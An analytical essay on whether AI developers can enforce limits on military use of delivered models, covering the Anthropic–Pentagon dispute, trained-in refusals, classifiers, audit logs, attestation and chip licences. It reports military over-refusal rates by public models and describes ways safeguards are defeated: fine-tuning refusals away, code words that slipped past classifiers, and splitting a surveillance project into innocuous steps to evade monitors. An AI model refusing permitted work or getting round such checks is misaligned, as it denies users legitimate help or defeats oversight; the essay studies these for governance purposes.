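The last two rows differ in what the developer knows about users and what it can withhold from them. A developer that has supplied an offline copy to one ministry knows who holds it, has a contract with that ministry or its contractor, and can refuse to supply the next version. A developer that has published the weights may not know who is using the model, and if it publishes the next version too, it cannot withhold that version from any one user.

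### Is each new version a fresh point of enforcement?

In every row except the first, the developer's remaining influence comes mostly through the next model. Anthropic has to train a new Claude Gov model to change anything, and it loses access again once the new model passes the customer's tests and replaces the old one.

The old copy will do next year exactly what it does today. It loses value only as better models appear and adversaries start using them. The D.C. Circuit made this point about systems "trapped in amber".

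The Pentagon's behaviour supports the court on this. In April 2026, about a month after the designation, Anthropic announced that it would offer a new model, Mythos, for defensive cybersecurity work. News reports cited by the District Court said that NASA and the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun deploying it. The White House budget office was reportedly preparing procedures to let more agencies do the same. This suggests that a good enough model can lead agencies to work with a developer again after a formal exclusion. It does not prove that the government will accept a restriction to get a new model, because the judgment does not state the terms on which the National Security Agency obtained Mythos.

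Each new version therefore gives the developer another chance to bargain, but the customer can turn that version down. The government did not dispute that the Pentagon decides when to deploy a new Claude model. If the testers find that a new model refuses too many requests, they can reject it and keep the old one.

The strength of the developer's hand at that moment depends on what the customer would lose by walking away. Let N be the value of the successor to the customer, O the value of the old copy, R the value of a rival's model and S the cost of switching to that rival. The customer's loss from going without the successor is

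N − max(O, R − S).

Suppose that N = 100, O = 60, R = 90 and S = 40 (invented numbers, as before). Switching to the rival is worth 50 and keeping the old model is worth 60, so the customer keeps the old model and loses 40. If the old model's value falls to 30, the customer does better by switching and loses 50. Ageing therefore helps the developer only until the customer would rather switch. Once the customer has paid to install the rival's model, S drops to zero and the loss is only 10.

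This calculation assumes that the customer needs the new version for all its work, but some prohibited uses may not require it. Matching purchased location records against a list of names, for example, may not take the best model available, so a customer could accept a tighter restriction on the new version and keep the old copy for the work that the restriction forbids. A contract could require the customer to delete the old copy, but the developer could not verify the deletion on a classified network. Supplying a new version would also not reveal what the customer had done with the old one.

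Limits on autonomous weapons may be easier to maintain as new models replace old ones. A military that wants a model to pick targets reliably has a strong reason to want the newest one, especially if Amodei is right that no current model is reliable enough. That need for new models would give Anthropic more influence over weapons than over surveillance, although the two sides seem to have been further apart on surveillance.

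A new deployment also lets the customer reopen terms that the developer thought were settled. According to Anthropic, the Pentagon did this during the talks about GenAI.mil. Anthropic had more to lose in those talks than if the old contract had stayed in place.

### How quickly could the Pentagon leave?

The Pentagon's search for a replacement gives a rough measure of S, the cost of switching. On 27 February Hegseth allowed up to six months for the transition, and in early March the Pentagon's chief information officer told its components to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

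Some civilian agencies stopped using Claude quickly. According to the District Court, the Office of Personnel Management blocked access immediately, and the Treasury's systems no longer offered Anthropic's models by the end of the following week. The government's lawyers described these agencies as "choosing amongst optional AI models", which, if accurate, explains the speed, since employees could switch to another chatbot. Contractors that had built Claude into their products had a harder time. Their trade associations told the court that members were having to re-engineer what they sold to the Pentagon.

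The District Court suspended the government's orders on 26 March but left the Pentagon free to change suppliers by lawful means. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the separate designation it was reviewing. Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reports that by June the Pentagon was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements for Claude across its classified systems.

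On 31 August, after months of security testing, the Pentagon added ChatGPT to its approved tools for unclassified work, according to *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026). ChatGPT and xAI's Grok joined Google's Gemini on GenAI.mil that day, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026). GenAI.mil, the platform over which the Pentagon had first asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions, now had three competing suppliers.

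The classified systems took longest to move. On 11 September the Pentagon was still preparing to move its last classified AI work off Anthropic's models and expected to finish by October, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). It is unclear whether the plan covered the National Security Agency's use of Mythos. Even on that schedule, the migration would take about seven months from Hegseth's order, a little longer than he had allowed, although officials had fast-tracked it.

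Seven months is a long time for a military to depend on a supplier it has publicly called a security risk, but a short time for a developer that hopes to enforce a restriction for years by controlling the next model. The D.C. Circuit gave weight to the customer's freedom to leave. In a passage quoted in Bot Mutiny, the court said that Hegseth had chosen "a clean break instead of courting the delay, expense, and uncertainty" of examining every contractor's use of Claude.

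The next switch will probably take less work, because the Pentagon has now tested and approved several suppliers. A single developer that tried to impose a new restriction would be bargaining with a customer that already had alternatives installed. However, if the copies the Pentagon gets from OpenAI, Google and xAI are as static as Claude Gov, they will also age and need successors. A restriction that all of its suppliers trained into their next models would be much harder to avoid by changing supplier.

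## Can limits be trained into a model before delivery?

A trained-in refusal is stored in the model's weights, so it is the only restriction that a developer can set before integration and that keeps working on a sealed network without the developer's help. If training could cover the uses that developers want to prohibit, and the customer could not undo it, developers could stop those uses long after losing access to the model. The evidence that this is possible is fairly good for restrictions on dangerous knowledge but poor for the two restrictions that Anthropic and the Pentagon fought over.

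### How does a model learn to refuse?

A developer first trains a model to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents. This stage, called pretraining, gives the model most of its knowledge, both wanted and unwanted. Developers usually teach the model to refuse requests later, by training it further on safety data, using either examples or preferences (FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*).

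A developer can train a model on examples, each of which pairs a request with the answer the developer wants. For a dangerous request, that answer is a refusal. Training adjusts the model's weights until it tends to answer in the same way. The developer can also train the model on preferences. The model produces several answers to one request, a rater picks the best one, and training makes answers of that kind more likely. If raters keep preferring a refusal to a recipe for poison, the model learns to refuse that request and similar ones.

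Training examples can't cover every request, so Anthropic also trains Claude on the broad principles in its constitution. These principles apply to more situations than a list of forbidden topics would, but they leave more to the model's interpretation, so customers will find it harder to predict what the model will decline.

These methods change what the model tends to do with its knowledge but leave most of that knowledge in place. Filtering the training data stops the model from acquiring the knowledge. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried this with biology that could help someone make a weapon. They used an AI model to compile a blocklist of technical terms from 24,453 documents on the subject, then searched the training data for documents containing several of those terms. In one version they discarded every document the search caught, about 8% of the data.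 In another they used a small classifier in the last stage of training to keep some of the harmless ones. The filtering used less than 1% of the computation that training required. The team then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights) from scratch on the remaining data. These models did poorly on questions about the hazardous biology and as well as an unfiltered model on everything else the team measured.

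In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens (words and word fragments) from the training data and kept the rest of each document. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. Their largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, scored at around chance on two sets of medical exam questions and showed no noticeable loss in other subjects. Although they knew less medicine, filtered models learned to refuse medical questions better than unfiltered ones did, so a developer can use both filtering and refusal training on the same model.

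### What can a model tell from a request?

The rule "Do not help make a nerve agent" is well suited to training because a violation can be identified from the request alone. A chemical-defence laboratory might have a lawful reason to ask, but the developer can decide that the model should refuse the laboratory too, with only a modest loss of legitimate use.

The rule "Do not conduct mass surveillance of Americans" is different because whether an activity breaks it depends on how many people are involved, what legal authority the agency has and how it intends to use the results. In an invented example, an agency wants to know who attended a political demonstration, where they live and whom they associate with. It has bought phone-location records and sends a model the ten requests below.

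| Request to the model | An ordinary reason to ask the same thing |
|---|---|
| Put location files from five vendors into one format | Traffic planning |
| Remove duplicates and impossible coordinates | Cleaning almost any dataset |
| Find where each device usually spends the night | Estimating commuting distances |
| Turn coordinates into street addresses | Planning deliveries |
| Match two address lists despite spelling differences | Updating a mailing list |
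| List devices that were in a certain square on Saturday afternoon | Counting a festival crowd |
| Find devices that are often in the same place | Tracing contacts in an epidemic |
| Draw a network from a list of pairs | Mapping a company's suppliers |
| Summarise these public posts by theme | Judging reactions to a new bus route |
| Write a short profile from each row of a table | Producing a staff directory |

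Together, the answers give the agency the names, homes, associates and opinions of most of the people in the square. An agency that did this for every demonstration in the country would be conducting mass surveillance by almost any definition. But an intelligence analyst could send the same ten requests about soldiers at a foreign base, and Anthropic's policy for the Pentagon allowed that use. A detective could also send them about the associates of one suspect named in a court order. The coordinates might show that the people are in the United States, but not whether a judge had approved the search.

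Training cannot get round this by making the model more cautious. The chance that a model refuses depends on the text it receives, so identical requests have the same chance of refusal whatever lies behind them. If the model refuses each request with probability r, independently of the others, the chance that a ten-request project meets at least one refusal is

1 − (1 − r)^10.

At a refusal rate of r = 0.05, the model would interrupt about 40% of the prohibited projects. To interrupt 90% of them, it would have to refuse about one request in five, which would also interrupt 90% of the permitted projects. After a refusal, the user can still continue the project by rewording the request or doing that step in ordinary database software.

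The example somewhat understates what a model working as an agent could notice. An agent that carries out the whole project in one session has all ten steps in its input and could infer their combined purpose. A model trained on broad principles might then ask what authority the user has. I expect principles to work better here than a list of forbidden topics, but the model can't verify the answer. Several analysts can also divide the steps among themselves. A deployed Claude model is static, so nothing it processes for one analyst changes how it answers the next, and only software outside the model could connect their requests.

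The ban on fully autonomous weapons is probably easier to train into a model than the ban on surveillance. If a customer connects Claude directly to a launch system, Claude's input will usually describe that connection, and training could teach Claude to decline or insist on human approval. But if Claude only labels objects in images and other software decides whether to fire, each request looks like ordinary image analysis.

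Filtering the training data would not stop a model from helping with surveillance, because the ten requests need only general skills, which the model also needs for ordinary tasks such as tidying a spreadsheet. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge, which a model learns from a small share of its documents, but fails for tendencies such as toxicity or willingness to go along with harmful requests. They cite other researchers who filtered out toxic text and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to manipulate.

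### Do trained-in limits survive further training?

Anyone who can alter a model's weights can train it further, and refusals hold up badly under further training. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 models with published weights, including five that other researchers had hardened. They altered each model in nine ways and scored its answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, with higher scores for answers that were compliant, specific and convincing. They counted a result only if the altered model lost no more than a tenth of its score on a general test of knowledge and reasoning, because a model that complies but gives wrong answers poses little threat.

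For each of the 21 models, at least one alteration raised the score above 0.74. Most of the models had 8 billion parameters or fewer, but larger size does not seem to protect a model. In preliminary tests, a 32-billion-parameter model reached 0.88 and a 70-billion-parameter model reached 0.93. One hardened model lowered the worst score by 0.12, but it scored only about 0.18 on the general test, compared with 0.45 for the ordinary version.

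Further training on harmless material can also weaken a model's refusals. An ordinary 8-billion-parameter Llama model averaged 0.35 after such training, compared with 0.85 after training meant to make it harmful. An agency that adapts a model to its own paperwork may therefore loosen the model's limits without meaning to.

Tuning a model for military work does not always remove its refusals. FitzGerald and colleagues at EdgeRunner AI, a defence contractor that builds military models, tuned one of OpenAI's published models for this purpose. On a test of 221 military questions, the tuned version refused 96.7% of the time, against 97.0% for the original. When the company then tried to remove the refusals, the rate fell to 29%. Refusals can therefore survive tuning by a customer that isn't trying to remove them, but they are a weak safeguard against one that is.

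Filtering a subject out of the training data lasts longer than earlier safeguards. Developers add those after pretraining, and they typically fail within a few hundred steps of further training, where a step is one adjustment of the weights. The filtered models that O'Brien and colleagues built still resisted learning the missing subject after 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of text about it. Further training on unrelated text didn't restore the missing knowledge either, though it quickly undid the other safeguard the team tested.

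Rathi and Radford found that their largest filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computation. When they removed whole documents instead, the fraction was about 1/30. The gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened as the models grew, which is encouraging for developers of far larger models. Filtering was also about ten times more robust to hostile further training than a leading method of removing knowledge from a finished model.

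*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) combined filtering with active suppression. The method repeatedly adjusts the weights during pretraining to make the model worse at predicting medical text. A 1-billion-parameter model trained this way needed over 20 times as much medical text to catch up with an unfiltered model as one trained with filtering alone did.

Some developers of biological models already filter their training data. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), the training data for Evo 2, a model of genomes, leaves out the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. The same paper cites evidence that further training on those genomes can restore some of the risky abilities, so filtering makes them harder to recover but doesn't rule it out.

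A defence ministry could easily manage 10,000 training steps. O'Brien and colleagues concede that this is not very much in absolute terms, and each of their longest attempts took about 17 hours on two high-end chips. They expect good training text to be the main obstacle for most attackers, and note that the wider collection of datasets and tests from which they took their biology material cost over $200,000 to create. Even part of that sum would stop many hobbyists, but a military could easily afford all of it and may already hold suitable documents.

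A ministry may not even need to retrain the model. The filtered models could use hazardous information well enough when it appeared in the prompt, so an official with the right documents could attach them. A second safeguard made this harder, but none of the team's defences withstood further training combined with supplied documents. Filtering mainly protects against people who don't have the hazardous information, and governments are the customers most likely to have it.

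A customer with a copy of a model may still be unable to retrain it. Claude reached the classified network through a managed service from Amazon, and a customer of such a service may be able to send prompts but not access the weights. A contract can also forbid further training. These experiments show what a ministry with full access to its own copy could do, but they are not evidence that the Pentagon has retrained Claude.

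### What do refusals cost in government work?

The 221 questions in EdgeRunner's test came from US Army veterans, including one with 20 years in the Special Forces. FitzGerald and colleagues asked the veterans for realistic, common questions that current models were likely to refuse. The results for some of the 31 public models were as follows, in per cent.

| Model | Answered | Refused | Deflected | Blank |
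|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 66.7 | 25.8 | 6.2 | 1.4 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 46.6 | 33.5 | 6.5 | 12.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 42.4 | 54.6 | 3.0 | 0.0 |
| Grok 4 | 42.1 | 45.1 | 12.8 | 0.0 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 39.2 | 45.1 | 12.8 | 2.1 |
| GPT 5.2 | 4.2 | 95.2 | 0.6 | 0.0 |

A deflection is an answer that changes the subject or stays too general to be useful. It may be worse than a refusal, because a hurried user might take it for the best answer available. The team thinks the blank answers came from software outside the model, and a supplier could presumably remove that software for a military customer.

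The veterans picked questions that were likely to cause refusals, so these rates don't estimate how often a soldier would meet one. EdgeRunner also sells an alternative, and its researchers argue that military models should refuse nothing. *ARMOR 2025* (2026), a benchmark of model safety in military settings, reports much lower rates, with DeepSeek R1 refusing 1.3% of its questions and Claude 4.5 Haiku 1.1%. The difference is probably due mostly to the questions.

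The few refusals in *ARMOR 2025* tended to be on questions such as when the rules of engagement authorise force or how to treat detainees. Someone who asks those questions may well be trying to obey the law, so a model that refuses because the subject is violent could make a violation slightly more likely, contrary to its developer's intent.

Neither test measured Claude Gov, which Anthropic says refuses less often. OpenAI's public model refused more than twice as many of the veterans' questions as Claude 4.5 Opus, yet the Pentagon later approved ChatGPT while removing Claude. The Pentagon seems to care less about refusals in a public model than about whether the supplier will relax them.

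The courts treated refusals to government users differently. The D.C. Circuit counted them against Anthropic, noting that they had happened "on more than one occasion". *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) quotes the majority's related fear that Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design" to block work the Pentagon considered authorised.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California gives a milder account in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026). The government's briefs referred repeatedly to the 2025 refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which the court attributed to the agency's use of the commercial Claude model. One possible explanation, though only a guess, is that a disease agency has good reasons to ask about pathogens in terms that would look suspicious coming from the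 public. Anthropic told the Pentagon during their negotiations that the problem was "now almost resolved". The court found no sign that the CDC suspected malice or negligence, or was unhappy with the solution.

The two accounts are compatible. Claude did refuse requests from government users, and the incident the government kept citing involved a product that Anthropic had not adapted for them. That incident is therefore weak evidence of how Claude Gov would behave in a military operation. It may also be unclear evidence about training, because the commercial service has software outside the model that can intervene, and the District Court did not distinguish between the two causes when it described the incident.

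The incident does show that a refusal can hinder a government user without anyone at Anthropic deciding to interfere. A military would presumably prefer to learn about such limits before its users run into them. A developer could list what its model will decline and give the Pentagon's evaluators sample prompts to test the refusals before approving the model. That should be feasible for nerve agents. For mass surveillance, the list would have to include requests like the ten in the table above, and a model that refused those would probably fail the evaluation.

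## What technical safeguards could keep working on the customer's systems?

A model trained to refuse requests can react only to the text it is given. Software running beside the model can compare requests from several analysts, withhold an answer, or keep a record for somebody else to read. On a classified network, however, the customer controls the machines and can usually change or remove whatever runs on them. Claude Gov's monitor shows that a developer can at least get a runtime safeguard onto such a network.

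| Mechanism | Who holds the key or reads the record | Works offline? | What it can express | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | Whoever runs the server | Yes | Rules that someone could check from the text | In commercial use |
| Tamper-evident log | An agreed auditor | Yes, with visits | Any rule that an auditor can judge from the record | Ordinary logs in use, tamper-evident ones for AI mostly prototypes |
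| Remote attestation | The chip maker's key signs, and the developer or an inspector checks | Yes, if someone carries the proof out | "Only this model, with this filter" | In use for cloud security, prototype for AI filters |
| Expiring licence | The issuer of the licence | Yes, with renewals by hand | How much computing, or for how long | On sale for some chip features, proposal for AI |
| Limit built into the chip | The chip maker or a regulator | Yes | Amount of computing, number of linked chips, perhaps which model | Mostly proposals |

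### Classifiers that check requests

A classifier is a second, usually smaller model that estimates whether a request or an answer breaks a rule. Anthropic writes rules in plain language, uses them to generate artificial examples of allowed and forbidden exchanges, and trains the classifier on those examples. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with two stages. A probe, which is a test that needs little computing power, screens every exchange using the numbers that the model computes internally while it answers. If the probe flags an exchange, a larger classifier examines the prompt and the answer together and helps decide whether to stop the exchange. Examining both together makes it harder to hide a forbidden subject behind code words. Testers had got past the older classifiers by having the model call dangerous chemicals "food flavorings".

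Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the older classifiers added 23.7% to the computation required and refused an extra 0.38% of harmless requests. The new system adds about 1% to the computation and refused 0.05% of harmless requests in a month of real traffic. Testers attacked it for more than 1,700 hours and found one serious weakness, but they found no single method that got detailed answers to all of their target questions.

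This design doesn't need an internet connection. A developer could deliver the probe and the classifier along with the weights, and the 1% overhead would hardly matter. But the probe has to be built into the software that runs the model, and the customer or its contractor operates that software. The classifier would also become less effective over time on a sealed network, because the developer couldn't update it when people found new ways around it.

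Anthropic built these classifiers to catch help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, not a surveillance project split into innocent-looking requests. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tested 17 monitoring set-ups on simulated transcripts, including some in which a user had broken a harmful goal into between three and thirteen harmless-looking steps. Given one harmful and one harmless transcript, the monitors that judged the agent's actions would rank the harmful one as more suspicious about 95% of the time. But every monitor was poor at raising its first alarm in the useful period, after the agent had begun to do something harmful and before it had finished. Each transcript also contained the whole project. If four analysts shared the steps, their sessions would have to be joined to give a monitor comparable evidence.

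In *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), OpenAI says that it will supply models for classified work only through the cloud, run and update the classifiers itself, and keep security-cleared staff involved. It says this will let it "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines, which include mass domestic surveillance. If the arrangement works as described, the Pentagon can't simply switch the classifiers off. However, OpenAI did not explain how a classifier would recognise mass surveillance, and running the classifier on a different computer doesn't make that easier.

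### How many alarms would be real?

Suppose a military network handles 1,000,000 requests a day and 10 of them break a restriction. If a classifier catches 9 of those 10 and wrongly flags 0.1% of the other requests, it produces about 1,000 false flags a day, and roughly one flag in 112 is a breach.

More generally, let b be the share of requests that are breaches, c the share of breaches that the classifier catches, and f the share of permitted requests that it wrongly flags. The share of flags that are real is

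b × c / (b × c + (1 − b) × f).

When breaches are very rare, a classifier's false-positive rate matters far more than the share of breaches it catches. Catching all ten daily breaches instead of nine would add one true flag a day, whereas halving the false-positive rate would remove 500 false ones.

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) found the same problem in software that looks for computer break-ins. Axelsson assumed a million log records a day, 20 of them left by intruders. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-alarm rate of about one in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At one in 1,000, the rate in the example above, only about 2% of alarms would be real, and Axelsson expected that nobody would still be responding to them.

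A false-alarm rate of 0.1% is not especially pessimistic. At Anthropic's rate of 0.05%, about one flag in 57 would be a breach. But the guard models in *PGuard* (2026) intercepted between 3.7% and 5.1% of harmless text queries on average. At 4%, the network would produce 40,000 false flags a day, and about one flag in 4,400 would be a breach. Military traffic may produce more false alarms than civilian traffic, since so much of it is legitimately about weapons and surveillance.

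If the classifier in the example blocked whatever it flagged, it would stop about 1,000 permitted requests a day to stop nine breaches. Most of the blocked users would be irritated and try again, but a few might be in the middle of an operation. Automatic blocking is easier to defend for something like nerve agents, where few users have a good reason to ask and the developer can set the threshold high enough to catch only blatant requests.

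Cleared staff could review the flags instead. At ten minutes each, 1,009 flags would take 168 hours, or the full working day of 21 people. If a second automatic check kept 90% of the true flags and only 1% of the false ones, reviewers would see about 18 flags a day, 8 of them real. This assumes the two checks make unrelated mistakes. In practice, they will often wrongly flag the same legitimate work.

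Reviewers could also investigate users who collect several flags. If the million requests came from 10,000 people and false flags fell on them at random, the chance that any one person would collect four or more in a day would be about four in a million. Investigating everyone who reached four would then produce roughly one false alarm a month, and would almost certainly include an analyst who sent all ten prohibited requests. But false flags would not fall at random, because an analyst with permission to track soldiers at a foreign base would collect them every day. A unit that knew the rule could also divide ten requests among four people to keep everyone below the threshold.

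So the reviewer needs to know more than the text shows, above all what legal authority the user had. The software could require users to enter a case or mission number with certain kinds of request. A reviewer could then check that number against the agency's files, if the agency grants access to them.

### Logs that an auditor can trust

An auditor who reads a log months later needs to know that nobody has edited it. One common method uses a hash, a short number that is computed from a piece of data and changes when the data does. Each new log entry includes the hash of the entry before it, so if someone alters an old entry, its hash no longer matches the one stored in the next entry. *AI Identity* (2026) describes a system that uses this method to log changes to language models.

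A customer that controls the whole log could still alter an entry and recompute every hash after it. To prevent this, someone else has to hold a recent hash. The design in *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) anchors its records on a blockchain, a public ledger that a sealed network can't reach. But a hash is short enough to write on a card, so an inspector could collect one every week and later check that the log still produces it, without taking any classified prompts out of the building.

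The chain proves only that nobody has changed what the software recorded. An agency could do prohibited work on a second copy of the model that has no logger, and the log of its permitted work would still be intact. Logs also create a security problem, because they collect a military's most sensitive questions in one place.

*IMMACULATE* (2026) describes a system for auditing commercial AI services, meant to catch a provider that has secretly substituted a cheaper model. The auditor sends queries that look like any other user's, then reveals that it sent them and demands proof that the declared model produced the answers. The operator must store about 1 kilobyte for each token of output. A million 1,000-token answers a day would need about a terabyte of storage a day, which a defence ministry could manage. The same test might catch a ministry that had substituted a retrained copy with its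 refusals removed, provided that the ministry couldn't tell which queries came from the auditor.

Logs are probably the best of these mechanisms for enforcing a restriction on surveillance, because an auditor can ask to see the court order. The software is not the main obstacle, since *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) includes a working proof of concept in Python. The paper also calls for field experiments on whether the possibility of an audit changes how people behave. No log format has yet become a common standard, according to *AI Identity*.

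### Proving that the filter is running

Remote attestation could show an outsider that a customer hasn't removed the classifier or the logger. It relies on an enclave, a protected part of a computer whose contents even the machine's administrator can't read or change. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, built a version for chatbots, which works as follows:

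1. The operator loads the filter into the enclave, and the hardware computes a hash of the program, called a measurement.
2. The operator loads the AI agent, which can stay secret, and the filter controls everything that goes in or out.
3. For each answer, the platform signs a statement containing the measurement and a hash of the prompt and answer.
4. The person checking computes the expected measurement from the filter's published code and compares the two.

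The last step works offline, so an inspector could carry the signed statements out of a sealed network and check them elsewhere. The hashes in the statements don't reveal the prompts, but the inspector would need to see a particular exchange to confirm that a statement belongs to it.

In tests on Amazon's cloud, the enclave made filtering and answering 25% to 38% slower. Producing a statement took about 100 milliseconds, and checking it took 5. The enclave needed a machine that cost 18.5 times as much per hour as the one that would have been enough without it, though the prices were only $0.19 and $0.01. Jin and colleagues also tried altering the filter, the statement and the answer, and the checks caught every attempt. But the language model ran on an outside service, so these figures don't show how much slower or more expensive it would be to run a large model inside an enclave.

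They also warn that proving a filter is running does not prove that the system is safe. One of the filters they used caught only 54% of the unsafe content in their test, and attestation would still have correctly confirmed that it was running.

Jin and colleagues wanted operators to be able to prove something to their users. In a customer-controlled deployment, the customer is the operator, and the developer or an inspector wants the proof. *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* (2026) explains that attestation lets a remote party check a machine before handing over any secrets, which can give the developer some control as well as information. The developer could deliver the weights encrypted and release the key only after attestation showed that the enclave contained the approved filter. If the enclave stayed secure, the customer couldn't run the model without the filter or copy the weights out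 to retrain them. A key server inside the classified network could check the enclave, so no outside connection would be necessary.

All of this depends on what the approved software allows. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) gives the example of an enclave that accepts remote logins, which would let an administrator change the code after the hardware had measured it. Outsiders must also be able to rebuild the software from its source code and get the same measurement. Otherwise they know only that the enclave is running some fixed program, but not which one.

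The hardware exists, and *EnclaveX* (2026) describes how a user can remotely verify that a processor is a genuine Nvidia Hopper chip running in its confidential mode. Large models need many such chips, however, and Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reported that the confidential mode did not yet cover work spread over several chips, though Nvidia had indicated that a later generation would. Ansari also recounts a series of successful attacks on SGX, an earlier Intel enclave technology, and sees a substantial gap between the protection cloud customers buy today and the protection needed against a state that physically holds the chips.

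A defence ministry is such a state. Whether this rules out attestation depends on how much the ministry minds being caught. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between opponents who will spend heavily on an attack but want to hide it and opponents who don't care who knows. A ministry that openly rejected a restriction could renegotiate the contract or find another supplier, as the Pentagon has done. A ministry that would attack an enclave is more likely to have accepted the restriction and to want to break it secretly. Ansari argues that hardware should aim to make tampering evident, as nuclear inspections do, rather than impossible. That lower standard might be enough against a ministry that wants to avoid being caught.

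### Licences that run out, and limits in the chip

Claude keeps working on a classified network whether or not Anthropic approves. An expiring licence would change this. In the scheme that O'Gara and colleagues describe, a chip measures its own work, for example by counting clock cycles, and slows down or stops when it has used up its allowance. To continue, it needs a new licence, which the issuer signs with a private key. The chip checks the signature using a public key stored in memory that its owner can't alter. Each licence names one chip and has a higher number than the last, so the owner can't use it on another chip or use it twice.

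In one proposal that Ansari reviews, a chip without a valid licence would run at 1% of its normal speed. Renewing the licence doesn't need a network connection. According to *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), people could handle renewals, so a courier might bring a new licence every month. Intel already sells licences that unlock extra features on some of its processors, but O'Gara and colleagues call research on licensing AI chips "nascent".

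A licence can limit how much computing a customer does, but not what the computing is for. A chip can count multiplications, but it performs much the same ones whether the customer is planning deliveries or tracking protesters. A licence would be useful because it has to be renewed. A developer that can't take back a delivered model could let the licence lapse, so it would have something to withhold even before the next model is due.

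Limits built into chips could also protect the safeguards trained into a model. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests chips that block training spread over more than 16 processors, or that train only approved models. Allowing only approved models would be useful to a developer, since further training is the easiest way to remove refusals. The 16-processor limit would do little, because O'Brien and colleagues needed only two high-end chips for their longest attempts to restore filtered knowledge. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that a related idea, in which a verifier approves each job before the chip will run it, is two to five years away.

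In the most detailed design for an off-switch, thousands of small circuits spread across the chip would each need regular permission to keep working. The circuits would take up less than 1% of a current high-end chip. Ansari cites an estimate that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to develop this kind of metering, which would then take another four years to become widespread. Somebody would also have to persuade armed forces to buy the new chips when the ones they already own have no such limits.

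### Could a military accept a lock that it doesn't control?

In war, any system that an outsider can stop has a weakness. A licence might run out while the courier was stuck behind enemy lines, or an enemy might steal the signing key. A classifier might block a legitimate request from a crew with 90 seconds to deal with a missile. The supplier might also stop the system for political reasons or on its own government's orders, which would worry a foreign buyer even more than it worries the Pentagon. Ansari thinks many states would find remote disablement unacceptable for this reason, however well the technology worked.

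Wei and Shu base the customer's case on "decision sovereignty", which they define as a state's authoritative control over policy, the routing of tasks between models, model versions, constraints, audits, and final action. Control over constraints includes control over what a model refuses, so a supplier's classifier on a military network would breach decision sovereignty even if it never made a mistake. They accept that a system that stops when a model is unavailable may be safer than one that carries on, but call it "strategically brittle" if nothing can take the model's place. They propose planning a reduced mode of operation in advance.

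The software layer Wei and Shu propose contains much of what a developer would ask for, including a rule that a model's output must not directly trigger the use of force, which is close to Anthropic's restriction on fully autonomous weapons. The disagreement is over who controls the layer. In their design, the state writes the rules and controls the logs, so it could drop the rule about force overnight without an outsider finding out.

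A developer could meet part of the military objection by recording prohibited uses without blocking them. A logger can't stop a missile defence system as long as engineers design the system to keep running when the logger fails. But logging can only deter breaches, not prevent them.

A government inspector could hold the key to the model's weights instead of the supplier. The inspector could release the key, renew licences and read the logs, all inside the classified network. This would address the complaint that a private company has a veto over military operations, but it would not satisfy a commander who objects to any outside veto. It would help the developer only if the inspector were independent of the people using the model. Requiring two or more officials to agree before anyone could disable a model would make abuse harder, but it would also make disabling the model slower in an emergency.

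An inspector could also approve a particular model and filter before installation and after each update, but have no say in individual missions. During a mission, a commander could override the filter by giving a name and a reason, which the log would keep. Nobody would then have to call Anthropic in the case of the 90-second missile. But a commander determined to break the restriction could do so, and the protection would then depend on someone reading the log and acting on it. If overrides became routine, reviewers would have to sort through many cases, most of them innocent, as in the false-alarm example.

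### The locks on nuclear weapons

The United States has accepted locks on its own nuclear weapons. A permissive action link prevents a weapon from being armed or launched until someone enters the right code. Bellovin (2004) lists enemy countries, terrorists and rogue American troops among those it should stop, but says the original concern was America's allies. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered these locks for US nuclear weapons in Europe, some of which were partly controlled by their host countries.

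Officers had resisted the locks because they feared losing their independence and feared that a malfunction would disable warheads in a crisis, concerns the Pentagon would recognise today. But the locks let the United States spread its weapons more widely across Europe while keeping control of them. The state controlled the locks and used them to restrain its own officers and allies. The laboratories that developed the weapons had no say in their use.

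It matters who supplies the lock. When the United States considered sharing the same technology with Pakistan, Pakistani officials worried that it would contain a hidden kill switch.

The nuclear system also separates control of the weapon from control of the operation. On missiles in silos and submarines, the links are already unlocked when crews fit the warheads, according to War on the Rocks, a defence and foreign policy website. A separate set of codes confirms that a launch order came from the president.

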